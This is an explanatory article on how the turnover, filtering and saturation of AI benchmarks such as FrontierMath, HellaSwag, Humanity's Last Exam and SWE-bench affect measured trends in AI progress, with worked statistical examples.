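# How the turnover of benchmarks shapes measured trends in AI progress

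## What is a benchmark trend dataset, and why does its membership keep changing?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or puzzles, and the score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. A benchmark trend dataset collects these scores over time so that people can estimate how fast AI is progressing.

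The simplest trend dataset records a single benchmark's frontier score, the best score any model has reached by a given date, over time. It stops being useful when the benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models score so close together, usually near the maximum, that the benchmark no longer separates them. On a podcast of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, the host Anson Ho said that most benchmarks now saturate within months, and very good ones within a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, gave GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from the end of 2023, as an example of a durable benchmark. He estimated that models took two years to saturate it.

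Measuring a trend over five or ten years requires several benchmarks, with new ones replacing those that models have mastered. This replacement of benchmarks in a trend dataset is called turnover. Some compilers also combine each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, called a composite index.

### Why a benchmark informs only in its middle range

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if they score between 0% and 100%. If it is so hard that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, or so easy that a good model and an excellent one both score 100%, the scores don't show which is better. Epoch AI notes in an introduction to its statistical method that models improve quickly, so they don't stay between these extremes for long.

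Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, express this with a formula similar in spirit to the ones behind educational tests:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same numerical scale. The slope, α, sets how fast the score rises with capability, and it is steeper when the tasks are closer to each other in difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

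On a benchmark with slope 1, a model whose capability is 2 units below the benchmark's difficulty scores σ(−2) = 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one 2 units above it scores 88%. Each of these 2-unit increases in capability adds 38 percentage points to the score. The next 2-unit increase adds only 10 points, for a score of 98%, and the one after that adds less than 2.

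Real benchmarks depart from the curve at both ends. Random guessing on four-option questions earns about 25%, so scores start there. Errors in the questions or the answer key can also keep the best attainable score below 100%. Using a single number for capability is a larger simplification, since one model may be better at code and another at images. Ho and colleagues accept this for simplicity.

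The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. Under the formula above it equals α(C − D), so it straightens the S-curve, and equal gains in capability raise it by equal amounts. The scores of 12%, 50% and 88% become −2, 0 and 2. The logit cannot restore information that the scores lack. On a benchmark of 41 problems, going from 20 correct answers to 21 raises the logit by 0.1, while going from 39 to 40 raises it by 0.7. Near the top, one lucky answer therefore looks like a large advance, and a perfect score has no finite logit.

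The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long a benchmark stays useful. The frontier score rises from 12% to 88% when α(C − D) grows by 4, which takes 4/(αr) years if frontier capability grows by r units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate r at 0.55, on a scale where WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, has a slope α of 1. Frontier scores would stay in that range for about seven years on a benchmark with that slope, and for less than two years on one with a slope of 4. A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty lasts longer, but at any constant rate of progress every benchmark eventually saturates.

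Burnham argues that a saturated benchmark is not a problem, because it is useful to learn that models can now do its tasks. A saturated benchmark does show the level models have reached, but measuring the pace of progress after saturation requires another test.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch to saturation

Epoch released FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. Older sets such as GSM8K and MATH were becoming less able to distinguish the leading models, which solved less than 2% of FrontierMath. As models improved on its three tiers of difficulty, Epoch added a fourth in 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the 50 problems in Tier 4, each spending weeks on research and turning the result into a question whose answer a program can check. This history comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article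 by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch once wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

The same article puts the best score at launch, on 11 July 2025, at about 5%. Five days later, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported 6.3%, for OpenAI's o4-mini. Epoch keeps 48 of the original problems private and scores models on those. A score of 6.3% is therefore three problems, and the two figures differ by less than one problem.

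The record then rose in uneven steps. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to 19% and that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the last record on the original problems, 38%.

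Epoch then changed the problems themselves. OpenAI had found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, so Epoch began an audit in which AI models flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians checked them one by one. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 on 12 June 2026, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on this version and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 97.6% for the new model, which corresponds to 40 of 41 problems.

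| Model | Problem set | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | original | 6.3% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 31% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | corrected | about 75% | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 88% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The two largest steps in the logit column are also the least reliably measured. The last step, from 2.0 to 3.7, rests on four problems. The step from −0.5 to 1.1 compares scores from before and after the benchmark was corrected. If no model could earn credit on any of the 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the original 50 was about 62%. On that extreme assumption, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% amounts to roughly 61% of the sound problems, and more than half of the apparent gain from 38% to 75% disappears. The true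 effect is probably smaller, because a model can sometimes earn credit on a faulty problem. Measuring it would require one model's scores on both versions.

Epoch had also changed the test conditions before that. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) per problem, because they were increasingly hitting the old limit. It then re-ran only a selection of recent strong models. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems and adjusted the scores of several models. So even a single benchmark is only approximately a "fixed set of tasks".

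OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, which could have raised its models' scores. If it did, the models should do worse on the 20 problems that Epoch holds back. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on those 20 and 25% on the other 28, although both sets are too small for the difference to mean much.

None of this puts the overall rise in doubt. Epoch now calls Tier 4 saturated because, across all attempts by all models, AI has solved every problem in it at least once, with GPT-6 Astra solving the last one. Adamczewski and Bloom had already introduced a harder test in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which presents 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A chart of "AI in mathematics" that replaced Tier 4 with this benchmark would show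 the frontier score falling from 97.6% to 3% with no change in the model.

### The main trend datasets

The best-known chart of AI scores against human performance comes from a 2021 paper by Douwe Kiela and co-authors on Dynabench, a platform for benchmarks that people keep renewing. Kiela and three colleagues published a successor at Contextual AI in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023). Both charts put different benchmarks on one axis by rescaling them. The best baseline in the paper that introduced a benchmark becomes −1 and human performance becomes 0, so if the baseline was 60% and people score 90%, a model at 75% sits at −0.5. Kiela and his colleagues added a new group of language benchmarks to the 2023 chart because the old datasets by then felt "almost prehistoric". One of these, SuperGLUE, had replaced GLUE, which models saturated within a year, and models saturated SuperGLUE even faster.

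Stanford University's AI Index is an annual report whose editors choose which benchmarks to show in each edition. Papers With Code was an online archive of published results, open to any benchmark for which someone entered scores, and Contextual AI drew on it for the 2023 chart. Epoch's benchmarking hub combines Epoch's own test runs with outside results, which Epoch uses to compute a composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes another composite index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, maintains a suite of tasks and reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate.

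The last two come closest to a fixed membership. The Artificial Analysis index has numbered versions (OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra cites v4.1.1), and METR also issues its suite in versions, so two models faced the same tests only if they were scored on the same version. The other datasets have no fixed membership. Epoch says it looks for benchmarks that models have not yet saturated, and it keeps adding them.

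A changing list of benchmarks also leaves many gaps in a dataset. The version that Ho and colleagues analysed covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but it has scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs, about a fifth. An early model and a recent one may have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI therefore uses models tested on more than one benchmark to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale, a method called stitching. Its index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to those two values. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a value, and it refits the whole scale as results come in, so an old model's value can shift a little even if nobody has tested it again.

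Any record whose members come and go can lead to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole population from only the members that remain. Investment funds are the usual example. Suppose ten funds open, five earn 8% a year, and the other five lose 4% a year until they close. The average return across all ten is 2% a year, but a database that lists only the funds still open shows 8%.

Compilers of trend datasets drop benchmarks that models have mastered, because the scores have no room left to rise. Other benchmarks fall out of the datasets because researchers stop reporting them, even though models never came near the maximum score. Most of the remaining tests are ones on which scores are still changing, and compilers add tests on which they expect scores to change next. If people choose the tests to suit the models, it is unclear what a trend across those tests shows.

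## How do benchmarks get into a trend dataset?

People match the difficulty of benchmarks to current models at three points before a score reaches a trend dataset. First, authors design a benchmark to be hard for the models of the day. Many then test candidate questions on those models and discard the ones the models answer correctly. Finally, the compiler of the dataset chooses among the finished benchmarks, preferring those on which scores can still rise.

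### Authors aim for low scores at launch

In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), El Filali and Bedar call a benchmark dead if the top model scores 80% on it at launch. They recommend that frontier models start between 0.1% and 10%. They also describe a more extreme approach from Ofir Press, a co-creator of the programming benchmark SWE-bench. In what they call the "-200%" mindset, questions should be so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better. In *Successful language model evals*, Wei says researchers stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE once models had saturated them, because it was hard to show big gains. *AutoBencher* (2024), a system in which a language model searches for new test sets, also includes difficulty for existing models among its three requirements.

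The logistic curve shows how much time this advice adds. A launch score of 10% corresponds to an α(C − D) of −2.2 for the best model, and a launch score of 0.1% corresponds to −6.9. If frontier capability grows by 0.55 units a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the frontier score on a benchmark with a slope of 4 takes one year to rise from 10% to 50% and about three years to rise from 0.1% to 50%.

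The ARC-AGI series has followed this approach through three generations. Its designers make every version "easy for humans, hard for AI", as they put it in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows the test-taker a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the rule that turns one into the other. The winner of its first competition, in 2020, scored about 20%, and the best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30. The winning team in that year's competition scored 24%. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all of the games, while frontier AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

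The foundation says the purpose of the series is to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, and calls this gap a moving target that makes new versions necessary as models improve. Under that definition, a low score at launch is part of the benchmark's purpose. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) also calls for tasks across a range of difficulty, so that the benchmark can separate systems at many levels.

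Finding hard tasks now takes a deliberate search. Reasoning benchmarks usually consisted of text-only questions that were easy to grade and that human experts could answer within hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this format obsolete and advises benchmark authors to give up at least one of these features. In one example, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked which step first uses each part. Top models scored around 40%. A benchmark built this way starts in an area where AI lags, so its scores may rise faster than AI improves in general.

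Choosing tasks that people find easy and models find hard also means that models start out behind people. The charts by Kiela and his colleagues set human performance at 0, so every such benchmark starts below that line. This selection excludes tasks on which models were ahead from the outset. The charts can therefore show models repeatedly catching up with people, but they give little evidence of how often models are ahead from the start.

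### Authors discard what current models can answer

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The organisers first tested each submitted question on several frontier models. A question with an exact answer advanced only if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question advanced only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to expert reviewers, and 2,500 ended up in the exam. A $500,000 prize pool gave contributors a reason to look for questions that models get wrong.

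On the finished exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its reasoning model o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description from four endings, only one of which is real. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, built it to succeed a benchmark called SWAG. Models had scored below 60% on SWAG when it came out, but Google's language model BERT soon reached over 86%, close to the human score of 88%. For HellaSwag they filtered the wrong endings and left the questions alone:

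1. They split the data at random into two parts.
2. They trained BERT on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other part, they replaced the machine-written endings that BERT spotted easily, and then started again with a new split.

They repeated this until BERT's accuracy levelled off, and then human workers removed machine-written endings that sounded realistic. On the final set, people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The filter also hurt other models, including an older system that had scored 59% on SWAG and scored 33% on HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues recommend that the field continue this cycle, with benchmarks evolving alongside models so that they stay hard, which would make turnover permanent.

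Suzgun and colleagues built BIG-Bench Hard by selecting whole tasks from BIG-bench, which contains more than 200 tasks from a large community of researchers. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. They also dropped tasks for practical reasons, such as having fewer than 103 examples or no human baseline, which left 23 tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the same number and the same rule about human raters.

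After models passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one to make *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. They revised each task until two of Google's models both scored below 70%. For a task on true-or-false expressions, they first tried longer expressions, but one of the models kept solving them with Python, so they worked written statements into the expressions instead. At launch, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%, on an average that gives extra weight to a model's weakest tasks.

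Filtering questions against models is still common. *ARCH-B* (2026) generated 2,200 questions for its image benchmark, tested four models on them, and sent only the 1,013 questions that at most two models got right to manual review. The counts imply that the four models averaged 36% on these questions, compared with between 57% and 71% on the full 2,200. *HeurekaBench* (2026) discarded multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answered correctly, to reduce the chance that a model could answer from its training data alone. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also removed questions that models had saturated, but it doesn't name the models, the threshold or the number of questions removed. It acknowledges that this leaves the effect on the rankings unknown.

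Benchmark authors usually filter out questions that are too easy but not those that are too hard, although questions no model answers correctly are just as useless for ranking current models. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026), which shrinks 43 existing benchmarks, deletes questions that every model gets right but keeps those that every model gets wrong, because later models may solve them. This is reasonable for a test meant to last, but it lowers every model's current score and keeps questions that can only raise scores later.

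### A filtered benchmark can understate the models that filtered it

Suppose a model answers every question correctly with probability 0.3, independently on each run, and a benchmark's authors keep only the questions it failed. Its recorded score on those questions is 0%, but the same model would score about 30% if they ran it again. This is regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for an extreme result tends to be less extreme when measured again. shash42's *What does your benchmark actually measure?* describes a case where a model gets 70% of questions right and the authors keep the other 30%. If errors were independent, a new model that was no better would score about 70% on the questions they kept.

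In practice, questions differ in difficulty, and a model tends to fail the same ones repeatedly. Let p be the model's probability of answering a given question. The question survives the filter with probability 1 − p, and a rerun then succeeds with probability p. The expected score on a rerun is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p, which simplifies to

rerun score = μ − V/(1 − μ)

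where μ is the average of p over all the candidate questions and V is its variance. If p is 0.3 for every question, V is zero and the rerun score is 30%. Now suppose that p is 0.1 for three quarters of the questions and 0.9 for the rest. The average is still 0.3, but V is 0.12 and the rerun score falls to 13%. If the model always answers 30% of the questions and never answers the others, the rerun score is 0% and the filter has introduced no error.

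Running the filter twice helps if questions differ in difficulty. In the mixed case, keeping only questions that the model failed on both runs lowers its score on a third run to about 10%, its true rate on the harder questions. If all questions are equally difficult, extra runs reduce the number of questions, but the model still scores 30% on those that remain.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, measured an effect of this kind. They asked crowd workers to write questions about a passage until a model got one wrong, and kept only the questions it got wrong. They did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, listed here from weakest to strongest. They then retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples, and tested the retrained copies.

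| Model | How often workers beat it | Original model's score on the questions it failed | Average score of retrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 0% | 11.6% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 0% | 18.9% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 0% | 16.1% |

BERT won about 53% of its rounds against the workers, so the retrained copies should have scored near that if its failures had been independent. They scored 18.9%, so most of BERT's failures came from real difficulty, though a substantial minority came from chance. The comparison is rough because the workers' tool accepted partly matching answers, while the final score counts only exact matches.

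In that experiment, RoBERTa, trained on the same standard dataset, scored 48.9% on the questions BiDAF had gotten wrong. A chart that starts at BiDAF's 0% would show a gain of 49 points. But retrained copies of BiDAF already scored 11.6%, so about a quarter of that gain does not require a better model.

The error is smaller when the selection rests on more evidence. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalyzes a benchmark that tests whether extra instructions, called skills, help AI agents. In cases selected because the agent did well without the skill, adding the skill seemed to lower scores by 16.1 percentage points, but the drop was only 0.5 points on trials that weren't used in the selection. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran a model eight times on each problem and kept the problems with a middling success rate. Their average success rate moved only from 52% to 55% when measured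 again with 128 runs. Eight runs leave less to chance than one or two, and errors at the two edges of a middle range partly cancel.

For the same reason, BIG-Bench Hard should be affected less than a set of questions chosen one by one, since it was selected by comparing average scores over at least 103 examples. Zellers and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining BERT in every round and testing it on questions it hadn't trained on. Phan and colleagues scored models again on the finished exam, so their launch scores aren't artificially zero. They attribute the scores above zero to noise in the models' answers, and they chose to keep the questions that produced those scores.

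A filter can also be fitted too closely to one model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a test of legal multiple-choice questions in which models saw only the answer options, so any score above chance came from clues in the options. The researchers filtered the questions until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 20%, but GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 52% on them. GPT-5.6 is also the stronger model, so the gap doesn't come only from the filter. Still, a new model can gain on a filtered benchmark partly because its weaknesses differ from those of the model used for filtering. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, made this easier to check by reporting results separately for 437 questions filtered against GPT-3 and 380 unfiltered ones.

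### What the compilers require

Epoch AI says it aims to collect benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used for its Capabilities Index. It attaches no numbers to these criteria, so two compilers who followed them could end up with different lists. The last two criteria also tend to conflict, because a new benchmark has few users and may be close to saturation by the time everyone uses it. A benchmark that meets both is probably already popular, with scores that are still rising.

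The index also requires scores to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out rankings based on head-to-head comparisons, such as WebDev Arena. Each model needs at least four benchmark results, which favours widely tested models, though Ho and colleagues found similar results when they varied this minimum. Developers can choose which scores to publish, so Epoch adds its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards.

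Epoch prefers unsaturated benchmarks, but it also added a set of older ones to cover a wider range of difficulty, using scores from developers' own reports. The data that Ho and colleagues analysed includes MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard, although the best models score above 90% on both. These older tests help to measure early models, which would score close to zero on recent ones.

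The editors of Stanford's AI Index choose which benchmarks to include, while the contents of Papers With Code depended on which results people entered. However benchmarks are selected, harder ones have kept being added. Ho and colleagues estimate that the benchmarks in Epoch's data have become harder over time as models have become more capable.

### Hard tests are good for comparing models, but they complicate trends

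Testers have a sound reason to prefer hard tests, because an easy test needs many more questions to measure capability with the same precision. Under the logistic formula, the information that one question gives about a model's capability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is again the probability of a correct answer. This product is largest when p is 50%, where it equals 0.25. At 98% it is about 0.02, so a tester needs roughly thirteen times as many questions.

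A launch score of 1% is also poor for comparing current models, because p(1 − p) is then only 0.01. Authors who aim that low expect models to improve, so they accept a weak measurement now to get a better one later.

shash42 argues that a low launch score is the wrong target even for benchmark authors. A model may fail because of something incidental, and developers who train for the benchmark will find the easiest way to raise the score, which may not be the skill that the benchmark's name suggests. Models can answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a test of understanding images, without seeing the images. shash42 would have authors minimise the score that someone could reach by optimising for the benchmark. On this view, a rise on a filtered benchmark mostly shows improvement in whatever separates the questions the authors kept from those they threw away.

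Selecting benchmarks for low initial scores does not guarantee that scores will rise, since a benchmark that starts at 1% can stay there for years. If a model scores 60% on the same questions two years later, models have improved at those questions, apart from any rebound caused by the selection.

Benchmark authors choose the low starting point. If they design a new benchmark every year to start at 1%, its first score will be about 1% however much AI has improved since the last one. These benchmarks also measure the pace of improvement only on tasks that models did badly when the tasks were written, and that pace may differ from the pace on tasks in general.

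## When and why are benchmarks retired?

Compilers and developers usually say they are retiring a benchmark because the best models have saturated it or because someone has found serious flaws in it. Many benchmarks disappear without an announcement because developers stop publishing scores on them. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted the benchmarks in the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only 4 of the models had scores for HumanEval, an older set of short programming problems, and 10 had scores for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

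Developers don't always drop a benchmark once models do well on it. The average score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, was already about 89%, with stronger models weighted more heavily. Yet 61 of the 117 models had AIME 2025 scores, more than the 56 that had scores for Humanity's Last Exam.

### A study of saturation in 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how many commonly used benchmarks have saturated. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 technical reports and similar documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and two more by searching for highly cited papers. They kept benchmarks from the developers' documents only if they appeared in at least five. They also required clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard with several models, and they excluded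 benchmarks that use images. Finally, they added some benchmarks to fill gaps, such as multilingual ones, for a total of 60.

They call a benchmark saturated if it meets two conditions: chance alone could explain the differences between the top models, and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best score, s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

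SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

Here n is the number of questions and SE is the standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the 1-point gap is 0.30 standard errors, and the saturation index is exp(−0.30²), or about 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

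That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, which treats MATH-500 as if it had only 22 questions. They chose √n because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and dividing by n would make almost any gap on those look meaningful. The table shows their five worked examples, and the last column recalculates each one using n.

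| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index | Index with the usual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

With the usual standard error, MATH-500 moves from very high saturation to low. Akhtar and colleagues tested how this choice of standard error affects all 60 benchmarks. The ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 benchmarks (18%) stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of how saturated benchmarks are relative to each other than of how many are saturated.

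The index also tests only the first of the two conditions. Its ceiling is the best score so far, so it can be high when models are far from a perfect score. LiveBench has the highest value in the table although its top models score about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated. Scores on a stagnated benchmark can start rising again. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1 as an example where a breakthrough in how models work could end the stagnation. A compiler who retired every benchmark with a high index would also remove some that models hadn't mastered.

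### Age, size and hidden answers

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the difference is not statistically significant. Of those released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. In a regression that included many properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent associations with the saturation index. Once Akhtar and colleagues accounted for age, they found no significant association between the index and how often other papers cite a benchmark.

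The finding on test size should be interpreted cautiously because the index is calculated partly from the number of questions. If the scores stay the same and the number of questions quadruples, the index is squared, so MATH-500's 0.92 would become 0.84 with 2,000 problems. A larger test does separate models more precisely, so the advice to write more questions is sound, but the formula would produce some association between test size and the index even if size had no effect on how quickly models catch up with one another.

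Akhtar and colleagues expected benchmarks with hidden test data to last longer, since developers can't train on questions they can't see. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but only 4 of the 60 were private, far too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. Hidden questions may also prevent inflated scores without stopping the top models from converging, because models that have all mastered a skill will score about the same whether or not the questions are public.

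Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. One example is BIG-Bench Hard, which Akhtar and colleagues list as unsaturated even though models had passed 90% on it before Kazemi and colleagues built a harder version. Missing scores may explain the discrepancy. Akhtar and colleagues warn that many leaderboards omit new models, developers report results selectively, and test conditions differ between leaderboards. They also measured each benchmark at one point in time, so they could not always tell lasting saturation from a temporary plateau.

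Their choice of sample matters even more for a study of turnover. A benchmark from the developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and every benchmark needed a fairly current leaderboard, which BIG-bench, for example, lacked. These rules exclude most neglected benchmarks, which developers stopped reporting before models had saturated them. The finding that about half are saturated therefore applies to benchmarks that remained in use, and the share among all benchmarks ever published could be quite different. Zhu and colleagues' data have a similar gap, since they started with 416 benchmarks and kept 158, partly because they dropped any with scores for fewer than three models.

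### SWE-bench and retirement because of flaws

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, then changes the code. Automatic tests that the model cannot see check whether the change works. The original version came out in 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems it selected after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the originals for errors.

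OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers checking each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. Others had tests for features that the description did not ask for.

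Models passed some of those 82 problems, which make up 16% of the full benchmark. If they could pass none, the highest possible score would be about 84%, close to the frontier score of 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the software had introduced this setting around that version.

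OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and check whether they had been exposed to the benchmark. For some problems, each model could reproduce details of the description or the original fix word for word, which suggests that these were in its training data. Faulty tests therefore lowered the score, while exposure to the answers raised it. A slow rise near 80% could come from either effect or from a real slowdown.

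OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The frontier score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

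If 30% of the tasks were broken, models could have earned at most 70 percentage points from the sound ones, so a score of 80.3% must include at least ten points from broken tasks. Models could pass some broken tasks because the tests were too lenient. The engineers found that 9.4% of all tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass, while the agents put less than half as many tasks in this category.

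OpenAI has an interest in how people judge these benchmarks because its own models compete on them. But it published evidence of exposure in its own model as well as its competitors', and gave examples that others can check. It also notes that AI models have made such audits much easier. Better models can help reveal faults in the tests used to measure them, as in the audit of FrontierMath, so retirements because of flaws may become more common.

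When one organisation retires a benchmark, others may keep using it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists the benchmark, labelled "Flawed", and Epoch runs 484 of its 500 problems. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, charts scores on SWE-Bench Pro since GPT-4o. A chart of AI progress in programming can therefore include either benchmark, both or neither, depending on who compiles it.

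### Replacing the tests in an index

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, replaced every test in its Open LLM Leaderboard in June 2024. The leaderboard ranked models that anyone could download. The old set included MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, and the new one included MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. Hugging Face gave both of the usual reasons for retiring benchmarks: models had become too good at some of the old tests, and some tests contained errors or had leaked into training data.

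Two of the replacements have since become too easy for the best models. In a May 2026 notice on classic reasoning benchmarks, Epoch AI used GPQA as its main example of a test that had lasted unusually long but was now clearly saturated. It said many similar benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming were also saturated. Anyone who follows its advice will replace old tests with ones that measure somewhat different skills.

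The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has repeatedly changed the tests it includes. According to VentureBeat, version 4.0 removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, and added tests closer to paid work. On 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, which removed another test and replaced three with newer versions. One of the new versions, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has harder tasks in which a model works through a computer's command line. The company said the harder tasks in the new versions separate frontier models better. It also gave more weight to tests in which models carry out long tasks on their own.

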